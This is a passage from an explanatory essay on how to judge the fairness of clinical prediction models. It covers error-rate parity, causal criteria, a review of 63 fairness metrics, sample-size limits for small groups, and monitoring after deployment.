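They also distinguish applying a rule impartially from having a fair rule. A triage system could consistently apply a rule that White patients go first and still be unjust. For a fuller standard, they use the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. In medicine, a patient has a claim on a treatment if she needs it.

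This explains why a missed diagnosis can be unfair. But Grote and Keeling infer too quickly that any difference in predictive accuracy between such groups will lead to unfair allocation. Groups can differ in accuracy because one contains more patients whose risk is close to 50%. To establish unfairness, a critic would have to show that the hospital had neglected some patients' claims, for instance by not looking for a better test.

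In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the same two philosophers argue that the doctor's final decision is what matters. Their main example is Pierson and colleagues' study of pain from knee osteoarthritis. Doctors often judge the severity of the disease from X-rays, using a grading system that researchers developed decades ago in a White British population. Black patients and poorer patients report more pain than this system can explain.

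Pierson and colleagues trained an algorithm on X-rays from a more diverse American sample to predict the pain that patients themselves reported. It explained much more of the racial gap in pain than the old grades did, and could make more Black patients eligible for knee surgery. Grote and Keeling suppose, for the sake of argument, that the algorithm is less accurate for White patients. It would then fail a parity test, but using it could still make treatment fairer if doctors recognised the weakness and corrected for it.

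The reverse can also happen. In Green and Chen's online experiment about criminal justice, participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to raise the estimated risk for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. An algorithm with equal error rates would not have prevented this. Grote and Keeling knew of no comparable experiment in health care, so it is uncertain how often doctors respond unequally to the same score. It is also difficult for doctors to correct for a known bias when they have little time and cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer.

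### Error rates as an alarm

A parity criterion can prompt an inquiry into whether a clinical model is fair, even if it cannot settle the question. Hardt and colleagues present their framework as a way to discover possible problems that need further scrutiny, so their disagreement with McCradden and colleagues is narrower than it first appears.

A study of chest X-rays shows how this can work. According to Gao and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* tested leading models that detect common diseases and found that they more often gave a false all-clear to patients in some under-served groups, such as Hispanic women. The paper argues that equal rates of missed disease are desirable even when disease is rarer in one group, because the patients whom the model misses are still at a disadvantage. This is a stronger claim than saying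 that a gap in these rates is a warning sign. But even someone who rejects it as a general principle has reason to investigate when a model gives ill people a false all-clear.

Matos and colleagues describe how one might investigate a model that helps doctors decide who needs a prostate biopsy. If the model recommends biopsies more often in one group, known risk factors should explain the difference. If they do not, the developer may have overlooked a risk factor or collected data from an unrepresentative sample. Biopsies give reliable labels, but the investigation still matters because some men may never have reached the clinic for a test.

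An audit can also miss a disparity. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit has at least three explanations: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal one. The result looks the same in each case. Missing diagnoses can also hide a disparity, because they can make a model look best in the group it serves worst.

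Which errors to compare across groups depends on the decision the model informs. For a system that warns nurses of sepsis, Roy and colleagues would compare the share of cases it misses in each group at a fixed rate of alarms. They cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay before effective antibiotics is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. A difference in false alarms would matter less, though too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones.

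### Causal criteria

The two hospitals differ in what causes what, so one response is to define fairness in causal terms. Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient would have received the same prediction if she had belonged to a different group. In that case, everything her group membership has influenced would change too, not just the group listed in her record.

In its simplest form, the requirement is too strict for medicine. At the southern hospital, a member of group 1 might have had a safer job if she had belonged to group 2, and her score would then have been lower, so the score fails the requirement. Even a perfect test would fail it, because with a safer job she might not have become ill, and her test result would then have been different.

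A more useful criterion specifies which causal pathways a model may use. Developers might allow a pathway in which group membership affects dust exposure, which causes illness, because it helps identify who needs treatment. They might forbid one in which group membership limits access to doctors, which leads to missing diagnoses, because the missing diagnoses hide patients' need for care. A model may need to use a pathway even if it is unjust. Dangerous work may be unjust, but ignoring its effects would deny care to the people it has harmed.

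Causal criteria can distinguish cases that parity criteria cannot, but they need stronger assumptions. Developers must know which factors influence which others, and must have measured or ruled out any common causes of those factors. They must also say what it would mean for a person's race to have been different. Paulus and Kent regard causal definitions as the most rigorous but stress that records of ordinary care cannot show that a model meets them without unverifiable assumptions. Hardt and colleagues chose an oblivious criterion partly to avoid such assumptions.

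An experiment by Roy and colleagues shows the danger of wrong assumptions. They created artificial patient data in which they knew the source of each disparity, then tested a diagnostic meant to identify it. The diagnostic does not estimate causal effects, but it too depends on knowing which features stand in for group membership. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of features, it identified none of the 48 disparities that came from the model and gave no warning of the error. The same failure could occur with real records, where nobody could check the result because the true sources would be unknown.

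Even a correct causal diagram would not settle which pathways are unjust. Suppose members of one group live further from the hospital, so they arrive later, when their disease is more severe. One developer may want the model to use severity because these patients need urgent care. Another may worry that if the model predicts survival, they will get lower priority. Both developers can accept the same diagram and still disagree about what the prediction is for. Drawing the diagram does at least force them to state their moral judgement, which can stay hidden in a table of error rates.

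### Sixty-three metrics and little agreement

Developers who want practical advice face a large and disorderly literature. Matos and colleagues searched for papers from 2014 to 2024 that proposed or used fairness metrics relevant to clinical prediction. Of the 42 papers they included, 20 came from research on AI, 14 from biomedicine and eight from applied ethics. Only 19 of the 63 metrics they found were designed for health care, and only one, net benefit in each group, measured clinical utility. The review left out causal criteria that require counterfactual predictions.

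Sixty-one of the metrics compare groups, and two compare similar individuals. More than half depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. The table gives the review's advice on some of the main metrics.

| Metric | Advice | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report it alongside false positive rates, at an appropriate threshold |
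| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine two error rates into one figure |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Desirable in principle, but developers should plot it for each group and also report how well the model separates ill patients from well ones |
| Equal AUC | Recommended with a calibration measure | The AUC ignores whether risk estimates are correct |
| Net benefit in each group | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale | It reflects benefits and harms, but needs more testing |

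The objection to equalised odds applies only to combining the error rates into one number. If a developer reports both error rates for every group, as the review suggests, readers can check the criterion. Suppose a model misses ill patients 10 percentage points more often in group 2 and wrongly flags well patients 10 points more often in group 1. The average gap would be 10 points, the same as if both errors were 10 points more common in group 2.

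Matos and colleagues also warn against interpreting a performance gap between groups without considering the level of performance. AUCs of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may have very different consequences from AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60. They favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity regardless of the consequences, and criticise existing metrics for providing little information about what happens to patients.

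Reporting guidelines leave most of these choices to developers. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, sets minimum standards for reporting clinical prediction models, and Chakradeo and colleagues say it makes reporting on fairness mandatory. The STANDING Together consensus recommendations aim to reduce algorithmic bias and make health datasets more transparent. They draw attention to the diversity of the data, because developers who compare error rates can overlook patients who are absent from the data altogether. Matos and colleagues find that both address fairness cautiously and with few specifics, partly because researchers have not agreed on what a fairness metric is.

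This caution has advantages. A guideline that required equal true positive rates would have forced our original clinic to withdraw needed treatment or give a lot of unnecessary treatment. But a guideline that only requires developers to discuss fairness lets them choose whichever metric makes their model look best. Publishing the four counts of correct and incorrect decisions for every group, with calibration plots and a reason for the threshold, would make that kind of selective reporting harder.

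### Small groups

Any such report is less reliable when it is based on fewer patients. Even with 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the original clinic's 20-point gap in true positive rates runs from about 10 to 30 points, if we treat those patients as a random sample.

The uncertainty grows quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, who may face disadvantages that separate checks by age, race and sex would miss. Suppose that group 2 includes 60 women over 75, nine of whom are ill, and that the clinic's real true positive rate for such women is 40%. The clinic has about a 10% chance of finding at least six of the nine. The audit would then show a rate of at least 67%, and these women would appear to do better than group 1.

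A rough formula shows how many ill patients an auditor needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates p and q at the usual 5% level of significance, each group must contain about

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

ill patients. For rates of 60% and 40%, the answer is 94. For rates of 50% and 40%, it is 384, which at a base rate of 15% means about 2,560 patients in each group. A hospital may never see that many members of a small minority.

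Checking many groups can instead suggest gaps that don't exist. If an auditor makes 15 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and there are no real gaps, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant. A developer could then withdraw treatment from some patients to correct a difference that arose by chance.

Roy and colleagues found that statistical significance was a poor guide to the size of a disparity. They compared error rates across 15 characteristics in artificial data on 16 diseases. The correlation between the size of a characteristic's gap and how often that gap reached significance was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. An audit that listed only significant gaps would therefore tend to overlook groups with few patients.

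Confidence intervals show this, but Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report them with fairness metrics. With an interval from 20% to 80%, a hospital can see that it does not know how well the model serves a group, whereas a single figure of 50% may reassure it. The hospital could narrow the interval by pooling records with other hospitals or collecting more data from the group. Grote and Keeling warn that people in small minorities would then have to share more sensitive information and accept a greater risk to their privacy for the model to work as well for them as for others.

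### Following patients after a model enters use

A model that passes every test before deployment can become less fair later. Matos and colleagues describe research on models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. Researchers built the models with data from 2013 and tracked their performance for ten years. In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between Black and White patients widened because performance declined more for Black patients.

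Continuous monitoring can detect such changes but is difficult to tune. Roy and colleagues tested a method that adds up small deviations in error rates and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which artificial patients the computer happened to generate than on the disease. A limit that worked for one set of patients did not work reliably for another, so a hospital could not simply adopt the limit used by another hospital.

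Error rates also don't measure what happens after the prediction, but a hospital can record whether flagged patients received treatment, how long they waited and whether they recovered.

Recovery rates alone do not measure the model's effect, because care may have improved or worsened for other reasons. A health service could introduce the model at randomly chosen clinics first and, for each group, compare patients' health at those clinics with patients' health at clinics still waiting for it. The comparison would include ill patients whom the model missed and would reflect how doctors responded to its scores. It would need many patients, and the results would again be least certain for the smallest groups.
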